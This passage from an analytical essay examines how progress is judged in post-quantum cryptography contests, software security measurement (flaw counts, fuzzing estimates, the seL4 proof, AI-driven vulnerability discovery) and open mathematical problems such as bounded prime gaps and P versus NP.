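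NIST says that security came first and cost second. In *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*, which covers a later contest, Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2024) add that a variety of designs makes it harder for one type of attack to eliminate most of the candidates. In the post-quantum contest, variety led to more failures. All ten failures were among the 16 choices that did not use lattices, and none of the 12 lattice schemes clearly failed. NIST could have had a much better score by keeping only lattice schemes, but a single discovery might then have broken all of them. Variety doesn't explain why the rejected schemes did better, though, since about half of them did not use lattices either.

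Defenders of the process can also say that schemes enter round two for further study, and that NIST should be judged by the schemes it finally told people to use. Cloudflare's *ML-DSA will have to do* takes this view of SIKE, which NIST had sent to an extra round because experts already had doubts about the information that was later used to break it. By that standard NIST has done well, because none of the four schemes it selected in July 2022 has been broken. But SIKE and Rainbow came close to selection, and four schemes are too few to establish a low failure rate.

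Bernstein is not a neutral judge. He has criticised NIST's process for years, gone to court to obtain its records, and co-designed several entries, including one that NIST standardised and others that it rejected. He published his data and scripts, so readers can check his count, but his explanation is harder to check, partly because NIST disclosed so little. He says NIST never explained how it reached 17 of the 20 rejections. Alagic and colleagues likewise say that their report focuses on why NIST selected schemes and does not justify in detail why it dropped others.

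### The record to 2026

In August 2024 NIST published standards based on three of its four choices: ML-KEM and the signature schemes ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. In June 2026 Cloudflare was still waiting for a draft of the fourth, FN-DSA. It reported that most of the traffic it handled already used ML-KEM. In March 2025 NIST also selected HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. HQC was one of the 28 schemes in Bernstein's third row.

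Three of the four original choices use structured lattices, so their survival so far is closer to one success than to three. This shared basis is why Anthropic's quantum algorithm of November 2026 drew attention even though it threatens no system in use.

NIST held the contest because of quantum computers, yet none of the 33 breaks in the 2023 study came from a quantum attack. Bernstein suggested that such attacks might be irrelevant to these schemes, or too hard to find, or that the rules discouraged people from looking. An entry failed if someone could break it with fewer than about 2^128 ordinary operations or 2^64 quantum ones. For almost every entry, the known attacks were closer to the ordinary limit, so people worked on ordinary attacks. Anthropic's algorithm makes it somewhat more likely that quantum attacks existed but had not been found.

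NIST opened the additional signature contest to find schemes that did not depend on structured lattices. It accepted 40 entries in 2023, cut them to 14 in October 2024, and kept nine in May 2026 (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2026). Two of its decisions resemble those that Bernstein complained about. NIST kept SNOVA after two rounds of attacks. It said that it had more doubts about SNOVA's security than about that of similar entries, but that the surviving versions had unusually small keys. Cloudflare notes that researchers have attacked SNOVA's special structure several times, and that the designers respond each time with a new structure and even better performance. MAYO, a related scheme with a more conservative design, has had no attacks on the structure it adds.

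The other decision was to keep HAWK. In 2024 Alagic and colleagues attributed this to its strong performance and warned that its security relied on less-studied problems. In June 2026 Cloudflare called the trend of attacks on related problems concerning. Anthropic published its attack on HAWK the next month, and the designers later withdrew the scheme. NIST had advanced HAWK twice even though experts had identified the source of the risk. Two examples are too few to show that NIST generally prefers speed to security, and a critic could have chosen them with hindsight.

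### Rules for a fair score

Bernstein took several precautions against p-hacking, the practice of trying many comparisons and publishing only the striking ones, which produces patterns even from pure noise. He used every complete entry that NIST had posted and compared selections that had actually been made. He left out NIST's later shortlists because they were short and recent. A shortlist that excludes every broken entry has a perfect record when it is announced, whatever the quality of the remaining entries, and attackers need years to find their flaws.

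He also warned against searching the 69 entries for the selection rule that would have worked best. Among enough rules, one will fit by luck (overfitting), so anyone who finds a promising rule should test it on a different contest. To catch clerical mistakes, he compared his list of round-one breaks with someone else's and investigated every difference.

These precautions leave him some freedom in choosing his rules. Most of the breaks were public before he wrote the rules down, and he could have used each scheme's largest parameters instead of its smallest. A score based only on failures also ignores usefulness. One of the unbroken designs that NIST rejected was a version of RSA with keys so large that hardly anyone would have used it. An organiser could get an excellent score by choosing only designs like that.

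NIST could do better with the signature contest by stating now what will count as a break and in which year it will count the breaks. It would have to track the five schemes it dropped in May 2026 as well as the nine it kept, and count schemes broken by the same attack as one failure. It would also have to pay people to keep attacking the dropped schemes, which may otherwise survive only because nobody is still trying to break them.

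## How can security engineers tell whether systems are becoming safer?

Cryptographers can estimate how much work the best known attack on a cipher would take. Security engineers, who protect whole systems such as phones or a bank's website, rarely have a comparable estimate. Their systems may contain millions of lines of code and change every week, and attackers can also trick the people who use them. A bank that reports no intrusions this year may have had some that it failed to notice.

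### Why safeguards pile up

As with ciphers, people can observe that a system is insecure, but never that it is secure. Herley (2016) starts from this asymmetry in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* and asks what it means for safeguards.

Suppose an expert claims that a password must have at least eight characters to be secure. A critic could refute this only by producing a shorter password that is secure. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't refute the claim, since someone may still guess it. The same reasoning applies to any claim that a safeguard is necessary, but a single successful attack refutes the claim that a safeguard is sufficient. New evidence can therefore give engineers a reason to add safeguards, but it can never show that an old one is unnecessary.

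Engineers can define security as something measurable, such as withstanding 10^14 guesses. They can then test whether a password qualifies, but not whether people with qualifying passwords lose less money. Alternatively, they can claim only that a safeguard improves security, and compare people who use it with people who don't. If both groups fare equally well, the safeguard's defenders can still argue that it is a second line of defence, like lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. They can also argue that the attack is too rare to show up in the comparison. If it hits one user in a million each year, researchers would have to follow millions of users for several years. Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the safeguard should make a visible difference, so that finding no difference under those conditions counts against it.

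Without such tests, the rules can together become impossible to follow. Experts tell people to use a different strong password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, 4,000 for the passwords and 525 to match each password to its account. Herley compares this to learning 1,362 digits of pi. Users have to ignore some of the advice, but experts can't tell them which parts matter least. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts disagreed widely about the importance of common recommendations.

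### How password rules were overturned

Researchers did eventually discredit some password rules. In the late 1970s, Robert Morris and Ken Thompson noticed that people chose English words as passwords, and recommended requiring capitals, digits and special characters. They assumed that users would then choose something close to a random string. They also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which was sensible but made that assumption hard to check. Herley and van Oorschot report in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that about three decades passed before researchers tested the assumption properly and found it was wrong. Other researchers found that when organisations forced people to change their passwords regularly, attackers could often guess the new password from the old one. In 2017 NIST, whose earlier guidance had helped to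 spread these rules, advised against requiring either special mixes of characters or regular changes.

Researchers had tested the reason for requiring special characters, which was a prediction about how people would behave. Nobody had found a password without special characters that was certain to be secure. Herley's argument therefore applies fully only when someone claims that a safeguard is necessary without explaining how it helps. Most safeguards come with an explanation, which engineers can often test. But the three-decade delay supports his practical complaint that the field has few ways of noticing useless rules.

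In a 2017 review, Herley and van Oorschot argue that to make security more scientific, researchers should state their assumptions, say what evidence would prove them wrong and then look for it, and judge safeguards by what happens to the people who use them. Researchers who publish an attack should also say which belief it tests, because they learn little from breaking a system that everyone already thought was weak.

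Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, reply that the demand for refutable statements relies on an outdated picture of science. It comes from a debate among philosophers of science in the first half of the twentieth century, whose terms later philosophers largely abandoned. Biologists and sociologists work out how something happens by combining case studies, natural experiments and controlled trials, and they seldom refute isolated statements. Security researchers already work the same way. Spring and his colleagues would rather ask why this work produces unsatisfactory results than whether it is scientific.

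Their account fits the fall of the password rules well, since researchers pieced together how people really choose passwords. It does less to answer Herley's main worry, that people will keep using a useless safeguard if their field has no way to discover that it is useless. He says this worry does not depend on any definition of science. The two sides agree on much of the practical advice, including that researchers should make their claims explicit.

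### Counting flaws

The number of flaws people find in a system, the most obvious measure of its security, depends on how hard they look. After the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, became public in 2014, the project attracted more money and developers. They found many more flaws, even though the library was probably getting safer at the time.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter tried to get round part of this problem by following the same code for years. They chose OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long prioritized security, and traced each reported flaw to the version that introduced it. Between May 1998 and November 2005, people reported 140 flaws, 87 of which were already in the first version studied. At least 61% of the code in the last version was unchanged from the first.

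Reports of those original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Half of the flaws found took at least 2.6 years to discover. A statistical model estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 40. This estimate is rough because only one of the seven models Ozment and Schechter tried fitted acceptably. The decline in reports is better supported. By contrast, Rescorla had studied other software in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* and could not rule out that people kept finding flaws at a constant rate.

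Ozment and Schechter point out that they had no record of how many people had searched for flaws, for how long, or how skilled they were. The number of reports might have halved because the searchers moved on to newer software. Differences in how heavily the code was searched may also explain why code added in the second version had 33 reported flaws per million lines, compared with 8.6 for the original code. The new code included encryption software, which attracts people who hunt for flaws.

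Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in the Mozilla and Tomcat projects, the number of flaws fixed rose and fell in proportion to the number of people fixing them. The counts alone don't show whether having more people led to more fixes or whether having more flaws to fix brought in more people.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable with age, but newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. An old program can therefore become safer as people remove its flaws, even if programmers get no better at avoiding new ones. A company that replaces its old code with new may lose some of that benefit.

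### Estimating what testing has missed

When a machine does the searching, engineers can measure the effort exactly. In fuzzing, a program generates millions of inputs, feeds them to the software under test and checks for crashes. If a week of fuzzing produces no crash, engineers still want to know how likely the next input is to reveal something new. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats this as a problem from ecology, where someone who has caught butterflies for a week can estimate how likely the next one is to belong to a species not yet caught.

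Suppose a fuzzer has run 10,000 inputs and the software has shown 200 different behaviours, 30 of them exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War, puts the chance that the next input will produce a new behaviour at

30 / 10,000 = 0.3%.

The estimate works because any of the 10,000 inputs could just as easily have come last. An input in that position would have shown a new behaviour only if no other input had produced it, which is true of exactly 30 inputs. If the fuzzer has run 100,000 inputs and only 20 behaviours have appeared exactly once, the estimate falls to 0.02%. A first crash would be a new behaviour, so if nothing has crashed yet, the chance that the next input causes a crash should be at most about 0.02%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also describes how to forecast the effect of running more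 inputs, which helps engineers decide when to stop.

The calculation assumes that the fuzzer chooses each input independently and in the same way throughout. Many fuzzers use the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones, so the odds of choosing a given input change as they run. Engineers also have to decide what counts as a different behaviour. The estimate covers only inputs that this fuzzer could generate.

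The estimate is a better guide to accidental crashes than to deliberate attacks, because attackers do not choose their inputs at random. Suppose a flaw appears only when an eight-byte field holds one particular value. Random inputs would trigger it about once in 2^64 tries, but an attacker who reads the code can enter the right value immediately.

### What a flaw costs

If a flaw in one browser sells for twice as much as a similar flaw in another, the first browser may be harder to break. Schechter proposed in 2002 that people should trade reports of previously unknown flaws openly, because the price would approximate the cost of the labour needed to find one. Ozment later suggested an auction. When Ozment and Schechter wrote *Milk or Wine*, several organisations were already buying flaws but kept their prices secret.

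Some buyers have since advertised prices. In September 2019 Zerodium, a company that bought exploits (working methods of using a flaw), offered up to $2.5 million for a full attack on Android phones and $2 million for one on iPhones. This was the first time it had offered more for Android, and its founder said that iPhone exploits were flooding the market. That is some evidence that iPhones had become relatively easier to attack. But an advertised price doesn't show that anyone sold at that price, and prices also depend on how badly buyers want to get into a particular phone. An exploit could become more expensive because a government agency has a bigger budget, even if the phone is no harder to attack.

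Bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws privately, can indicate how much it costs to find a flaw. An unclaimed bounty of $500 shows very little, but if a company offers $100,000 for a serious flaw and nobody claims the money for two years, finding one probably costs more than that. This holds only if capable people knew about the offer, trusted the company to pay, and could not get more elsewhere.

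### What the seL4 proof covered

Engineers can also try to prove that whole classes of flaw are absent. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. It has 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024). In 2013 its developers proved that it enforced a given policy on the flow of information. For example, if the policy barred one program from learning another's secrets, the kernel would not pass them on.

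In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in the design of most modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but the work can still change how long later operations take, and an attacker who measures those times can sometimes infer secret data. A program running on an affected processor could therefore learn secrets that the seL4 kernel was supposed to keep from it.

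The theorem was still correct, because it described a model in which programs communicate through stored data and not through timing. The developers had said that the proof did not cover timing, but a user who read only that seL4 was "verified" could easily have missed this. Böhme argues that restoring the guarantee would mean specifying every way timing may depend on a secret, and that new processor designs may add more of them.

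Engineers may also fail to think of a requirement. In 2018 Google released a tool for cropping images on Android phones, and five years later researchers found that the parts people had cropped out, such as the number on a credit card, could still be in the file. A proof that the tool met its specification would not have helped if nobody had specified that cropping must delete data.

Herley and van Oorschot value a proof because it concentrates doubt on the assumptions. Before the seL4 proof, a worried user had to consider every line of the kernel as well as the hardware, but afterwards the user could focus mostly on the hardware and the policy. Böhme recommends treating each later failure as a test of the verification method too. After Spectre, for example, engineers should repair the system and change the method so that it would catch similar flaws.

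### What AI found in old software

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, including most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Another had gone unnoticed in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, even though automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. A test can evidently run a line of code without testing everything the line can do, so the choice of what counts as a behaviour matters a great deal in fuzzing.

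By late May, Anthropic had used a Claude model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had found 23,019 suspected flaws. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those that the model rated as serious. They confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two releases before. Firefox is unlikely to have become ten times more flawed over two releases, so the increase mainly reflects a better or larger search.

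Earlier reviews had missed a lot, as they had with HAWK. The evidence from curl, a heavily reviewed program for transferring data, is more encouraging. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's developers had reportedly already used several AI tools, which may have found most of the flaws Mythos could detect. A different kind of search might still find more.

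Epoch AI counted serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations and found totals 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, so the organisations were also searching much more than before. Epoch AI therefore could not tell how much better Mythos was than earlier models at finding flaws on the same budget.

Finding a flaw doesn't make users safer until someone repairs it. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. Anthropic said it was withholding details to protect users until repairs were available, and that some volunteer developers had asked it to send reports more slowly. In September, the security company VulnCheck calculated from Anthropic's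 records that developers had received only 9.8% of the findings and had fixed 202, or 0.8% of the total. Meanwhile, attackers with similar models may find the same flaws, so users could be less safe for a time even though engineers know more.

AI could help engineers separate the number of flaws in a program from the effort spent looking for them. Engineers could give the same model the same budget to search the program's 2020 and 2026 releases, then compare the number of confirmed serious flaws. The model's training data would have to exclude reports of the 2020 release's flaws, or that release would look worse than it was. The comparison would still cover only the kinds of flaw that the model can find.

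## How do mathematicians judge progress on a problem nobody has solved?

Mathematicians get a trustworthy answer once someone finishes a proof, especially if a proof checker (a program such as Lean) has verified it, whereas security engineers may never find out whether a system was safe. But some mathematical problems stay open for a century or more, and in the meantime people have to decide which approaches are worth years of work. They look for signs that an approach is making progress, though any of these signs can mislead them.

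### Gaps between primes

Some partial results are weaker versions of the open problem that contain a number mathematicians can improve. The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, as 11 and 13 do. In May 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than 70 million. Nobody had previously proved this for any fixed number, however large. Green (2014), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, recounts how an online collaboration, Polymath, cut the bound to 4,680, and how James Maynard and Terence Tao then found a much simpler proof that gave 600. Polymath used the new method to reach 246 in 2014. That remained the record until Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, proved a bound of 240. Within days, AI companies announced bounds of 212, 188 and 186.

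The size of an improvement is a poor guide to its importance. According to *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), improving a single crude estimate in Zhang's paper lowered the bound to 63,374,611, and another easy change a week later lowered it to 59,874,594. Stadlmann's improvement of 6 was the smallest possible, but it combined the advantages of two techniques, and she offered it as a proof of concept. Weijie Su, the OpenAI researcher who obtained 186 with an AI model, said in an interview, *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026), that the last step, from 188 to 186, had taken the most work. He did not consider the result a major breakthrough, whereas Zhang had changed mathematicians' view of whether the problem was solvable.

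How much further the number can fall depends on how the method works. Mathematicians choose a pattern of numbers, such as n, n + 2 and n + 6, and slide it along the number line. (The pattern n, n + 2, n + 4 would be useless, because one of the three is always a multiple of 3.) They give more weight to positions where the pattern looks likely to contain primes. If the weighted average number of primes in the pattern is more than one, the pattern must contain at least two primes at some position, and those two differ by at most the width of the pattern. The narrowest usable pattern of 50 numbers has width 246, and the narrowest of 49 has width 240.

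In the basic version of the method, a pattern of k numbers works if a certain score, M_k, exceeds 4. Lewulis (2026), in *Clusters of primes revisited*, lists the scores that Polymath could guarantee, which were 3.986 for 53 numbers and 4.002 for 54. *Discovery and certification of sieve constants improve prime gap bounds* (2026) gives a ceiling on the score:

M_k ≤ (k / (k − 1)) × log k,

where log is the natural logarithm. For 50 numbers the ceiling is 3.992, so the basic version cannot work with 50 numbers however cleverly anyone chooses the weights. For 51 it is 4.010. Polymath therefore knew that the basic version had almost nothing left to give, and got down to 50 numbers by modifying it.

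The parity barrier prevents this whole family of methods, called sieves, from lowering the bound to 2. Sieves filter out numbers with small factors, but alone they cannot reliably distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from numbers with an even number. A prime has one prime factor and a product of two primes has two, so a sieve cannot rule out that every promising pair includes a product of two primes. Chen Jingrun ran into the same barrier with a different weakening of the conjecture. In 1973 he proved that infinitely many primes p have a p + 2 that is either prime or a product of two primes. The fall in the bound from 70 million to 186 therefore measures how well mathematicians have exploited one method, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate it to 2, because they already know the method cannot get there without a new idea.

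### Theorems that depend on a conjecture

A conditional theorem has the form "if this conjecture is true, then so is that". Zhang built his proof on one. If we divide large primes by 10, the remainders 1, 3, 7 and 9 each turn up about a quarter of the time. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem of 1965 shows that primes up to x are spread evenly in this way, on average, over divisors up to about the square root of x. In 2005 Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım showed that if the same held for divisors even slightly beyond the square root, infinitely many pairs of primes would lie within some fixed distance of each other. Zhang proved enough of this condition, for a restricted set of divisors, to make their argument work.

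The conditional theorem gave a sufficient condition, but many took it as a guide to what was necessary. A few months later Maynard proved a bound of 600 using better weights and only the 1965 theorem.

Conditional theorems also help mathematicians distinguish the weaknesses of a method from their own ignorance about primes. The Elliott–Halberstam conjecture extends the even spread to divisors almost as large as x. If it is true, the score needs to exceed only 2, and a pattern of five numbers with a score of at least 2.007 lowers the bound to 12. A more general form of the conjecture lowers it to 6. Polymath also showed that, even under that general form, the parity barrier prevents sieve methods of this kind from getting below 6. These methods therefore could not prove the twin prime conjecture even if mathematicians fully understood how primes are spread among remainders.

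### Translating the problem or simplifying it

Mathematicians can also reduce one problem to another by proving that a solution to the second would solve the first. This helps only if they know more about the second problem than the first.

Tao's *What is good mathematics?* describes a successful case. In 1975, Endre Szemerédi proved that any set containing a positive fraction of the whole numbers, even one in a million, contains arbitrarily long runs of evenly spaced numbers, such as 5, 12, 19, 26. His proof was very intricate. Hillel Furstenberg then treated the set as a record of the times at which a moving system visits some region, so a run of evenly spaced numbers became a series of visits at equal intervals. He showed that Szemerédi's theorem was equivalent to a statement about systems returning to where they had been, a subject already studied in a branch of mathematics called ergodic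 theory. This gave him a new proof, and he and others went on to prove related theorems, many of which had no elementary proof when Tao wrote. Those further theorems are the best evidence that the translation did more than restate the problem.

Another approach is to solve the same problem in a simpler setting. In 2018 Will Sawin and Mark Shusterman proved a version of the twin prime conjecture for polynomials with coefficients in certain finite number systems, where a polynomial counts as prime if it does not factor into smaller ones. Encouragingly, they overcame the parity barrier, but they used derivatives to do it. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so nobody knows how to transfer the central step. A solved analogue makes the original conjecture more believable, but it may do little to bring a proof closer. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent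 checks* (2026) reports a case where this approach may have helped more, saying that the search that led to the proof it describes also began in a simpler setting.

### When the numbers mislead

Anyone with a computer can test a conjecture about primes on billions of cases. The logarithmic integral, a formula mathematicians had in the nineteenth century, estimates how many primes lie below a given number. It gives about 78,628 primes below one million, where the true count is 78,498, and about 50,849,235 below one billion, where the true count is 50,847,534. The estimate is slightly too high everywhere anyone has checked, so it would be natural to conjecture that it always is.

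In 1914 John Littlewood proved that the logarithmic integral, an estimate of the number of primes below x, is sometimes too low, and that the estimate and the true count overtake each other infinitely often. The first crossing is probably near 10^316, far too large to reach by direct counting. The effect that eventually makes the estimate too low grows roughly like log log log x, which is still only about 1.3 when x is 10^19. The billion cases that supported the conjecture that the estimate is always too high therefore all came from the range where it looks true.

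Numerical evidence is more convincing when it tests a precise prediction. In 1923 G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood gave a formula for estimating the number of twin primes up to any point. It predicts about 440,368 pairs below 100 million, and there are 440,312. A wrong theory would be unlikely to match that closely, which is one reason mathematicians are so confident that the twin prime conjecture is true. They have been confident for a century, but this has not led them to a proof.

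### Barriers around P versus NP

A barrier result is a proof that a whole class of methods cannot solve a given problem. Felix Behrend gave an early example in 1946, when Szemerédi's theorem was still a conjecture. He constructed fairly dense sets with no three evenly spaced members. Tao notes that this ruled out a large class of elementary approaches, so any proof of the conjecture had to be difficult.

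Barriers have mattered most in the P versus NP problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Deciding whether a giant sudoku grid has a solution is in NP, because a computer can quickly check a completed grid. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. To prove it, they would have to rule out every fast algorithm for at least one NP problem, much as proving a cipher secure would require ruling out every attack.

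In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay ruled out one family of proofs by imagining computers with access to an "oracle", a box that instantly answers questions of some fixed kind. Many arguments about computers relativize, meaning they remain valid if every computer in them gets the same box. Baker, Gill and Solovay described one box so powerful that P and NP become equal. They also described a box with an item hidden in one of 2^n places. A computer can check a suggested place with one question but may need about 2^n questions to find the item, so with this box P and NP differ. A relativizing proof would have to give the same answer with both boxes, so no such proof can settle whether P equals NP. This excludes the simplest uses of diagonalization, the technique Alan Turing used to show that some problems cannot be solved by any computer.

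Researchers then turned to circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates. They hoped to prove that some NP problem needs large circuits by finding a property that it has and no problem with small circuits has. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich called such a proof "natural" if a random function has a reasonable chance of having the property and a computer can test for it efficiently, given the function's complete table of values. Cryptographers build functions that have small circuits but that, they believe, no efficient test can tell from random ones. A natural proof would supply such a test, because random functions would often have the property and the cryptographers' functions never would. So if the cryptographers are right, no natural proof can show that an NP problem needs large circuits. Razborov and Rudich also showed that many of the field's best proofs about weaker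 kinds of circuit were natural.

Around 1990 other researchers proved theorems that do not relativize. They turned logical formulas into polynomials, which they could evaluate at values other than 0 (false) and 1 (true). In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the box to allow for this technique by letting some of the computers also query a polynomial that agrees with the box's answers. The theorems proved with polynomials still hold after this change, or "algebrize". But the answer to P versus NP still depends on which box is used, so the technique alone cannot settle the problem.

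The three barrier proofs count as progress because each shows that a kind of method cannot solve the problem, no matter who uses it. When a talented person merely tries a method and fails, someone better may still succeed with it. When attacks on SIKE stopped improving, cryptographers could not tell whether the reason lay in SIKE or in the techniques they knew. A barrier result can settle that kind of question. Barriers also change how experts value partial results. In 2010 Ryan Williams proved that a very large class of problems contains some that a weak type of circuit cannot handle efficiently. The theorem is far from settling P versus NP, but experts prized it partly because its proof avoids all three barriers. However, barriers do not show how far away the answer is, and each applies only to methods that fit its definition.

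### The Langlands program

Some mathematicians work for decades on a research program with no single theorem at the end. The Langlands program began in 1967 with a letter from Robert Langlands to André Weil. It is a web of conjectures linking number theory with the study of highly symmetric functions, and one of the simplest links concerns the equation

y² + y = x³ − x².

For each prime p, we can count the pairs of remainders x and y that satisfy the equation when we keep only remainders after division by p. For 2, 3, 5 and 7 there are 4, 4, 4 and 9 solutions. Now take the infinite product

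q(1 − q)²(1 − q²)²(1 − q³)² … × (1 − q¹¹)²(1 − q²²)²(1 − q³³)² …

and multiply it out. The coefficients of q², q³, q⁵ and q⁷ are −2, −1, 1 and −2. Subtract each coefficient from its prime and we get 4, 4, 4 and 9 again. The pattern holds for every prime. Nothing in the equation suggests that it should have anything to do with the product.

Mathematicians judge the program largely by what such links allow them to prove. In the 1990s Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved that a large family of equations have partners of this kind, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed. This was strong evidence for the program's value because Fermat's problem was three centuries older than Langlands's letter. The program would be much harder to assess if it solved only problems that came out of the program itself.

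In 2024 Dennis Gaitsgory, Sam Raskin and seven colleagues posted a proof of the geometric Langlands conjecture, a counterpart of the original conjectures in which geometric surfaces replace number systems. The proof fills five papers and more than 800 pages. It does not settle the original conjectures, and mathematicians are still working out how much of it will carry over. An earlier form of the geometric conjecture had turned out to be false, and Gaitsgory and Dima Arinkin had to correct it. Such corrections are normal, but if the people running a research program can revise its goals, outsiders have more reason to look at how much it has helped with problems they already cared about.

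### What is the progress for?

Even when mathematicians agree on what someone has proved, they may disagree about how much it matters. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn proposed a clearer division between speculation and proof, and criticised William Thurston's work in geometry as a "grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints". Thurston replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that the aim is to help people understand mathematics and that theorems are only part of this. He thought the computer-assisted proof that four colours suffice for any map made people uneasy because they wanted to understand the proof, and that few really doubted the result. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers who quote the essay often forget that he was defending his own work.

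Thurston's best evidence is a self-critical account of his early work on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He quickly proved several major theorems, but within a couple of years people were leaving the subject, and mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of it because he was "cleaning it out". He believed that plenty of approachable questions remained, but his papers assumed background that few readers had, and he had left others little chance to earn credit. Someone who counted theorems would judge this period a great success. In his next subject he spent years explaining his ideas, and mailed course notes to about 1,200 people.

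In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn accept that Thurston identified real weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate. But they warn him against generalising from his own case, since informal understanding may be enough only for someone of his extraordinary ability. Thurston's account of why people stopped working on foliations is one participant's memory, and subjects go out of fashion for other reasons too.

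Timothy Gowers's *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000) distinguishes mathematicians who want to understand theories mainly so that they can solve problems from those who solve problems mainly to understand theories better. Gowers defended the problem-solvers, particularly those in combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements. Theory-builders tended to see that field as a collection of unrelated puzzles, but he argued that its lasting achievements are general principles that nobody writes down as theorems. One is that if you cannot construct an object with the properties you want, you should try to show that a random object is likely to have them. So a result of little interest in itself may be important because mathematicians can learn a technique from its proof.

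Tao lists 21 ways in which mathematics can be good, including rigour, beauty, usefulness and exposition, and does not think anyone can rank them. What a subject needs most depends on its current state. He describes subjects that are active but making little progress, such as one full of astounding conjectures with no hope of proof, or one that keeps restating old results in ever more technical language. He also tentatively suggests that work that is good in one way tends to lead to work that is good in others. For example, Szemerédi's proof contained a lemma about very large networks that later proved useful across graph theory and computer science. By this standard, though, it may take decades to find out how good a piece of work was.

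These views conflict most sharply over a correct proof that nobody understands. Thurston would see little progress until someone could explain it, a problem-solver would at least count the problem as solved, and under Tao's approach the proof would earn credit for some qualities and not others. Until recently the disagreement rarely mattered, because people usually had to understand a good deal to prove anything hard. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao argues that mathematicians could judge work by its outcomes until AI produced outcomes without the process. He now treats a result's arrival in textbooks as the highest form of success. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, likewise holds that whoever proves a theorem must explain which steps are new, and that badly explained ideas do not enter the canon.

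### A precise target and trained taste

Most of these judgements depend on the problem being stated precisely. Everyone can see that 186 is closer to 2 than 246 is, and Razborov and Rudich could rule out a class of proofs only because both the problem and the class were exactly defined. When the goal is vaguer, as in the Langlands program, mathematicians rely more on how much the work helps with other problems.

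Even when a problem is stated precisely, mathematicians rely on taste to judge whether a partial result brings them closer to a solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems for testing AI, sorted by how important mathematicians think they are. Epoch AI adds that nobody can know which of the problems need new theory until people analyse the solutions.

Mathematicians form this taste on problems that someone has solved. In 1953 Klaus Roth proved the case of Szemerédi's theorem for runs of three numbers. He and many others then spent years trying to extend his method to runs of four, without full success. Nobody fully understood the obstacle until Gowers's work in the 1990s. Szemerédi succeeded by developing one part of Roth's argument and leaving out another. Roth's theorem was a step towards the full proof, but nobody in 1960 could have said which part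 of his argument to keep. Taste formed on solved problems may also be biased, because the problems that remain open may be the ones where the usual signs of progress mislead. The hiring manager had the same difficulty because she could not learn about the applicants she rejected.

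## How well did mathematicians' judgements hold up when problems were solved?

In 2026 mathematicians could check their judgements against an unusually large number of newly solved problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within about six months, during a wave of results from AI models. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. The earlier rate was below one problem a year, so extrapolating from it would have predicted at most one solution in those six months.

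Forecasts based on past experience failed badly, but they assumed that people would solve the problems. A mathematician who says a problem is far from being solved is guessing about future researchers as well as judging the problem. The date of the solution tests that guess, but someone has to read the proof to see whether she was right about what the problem required.

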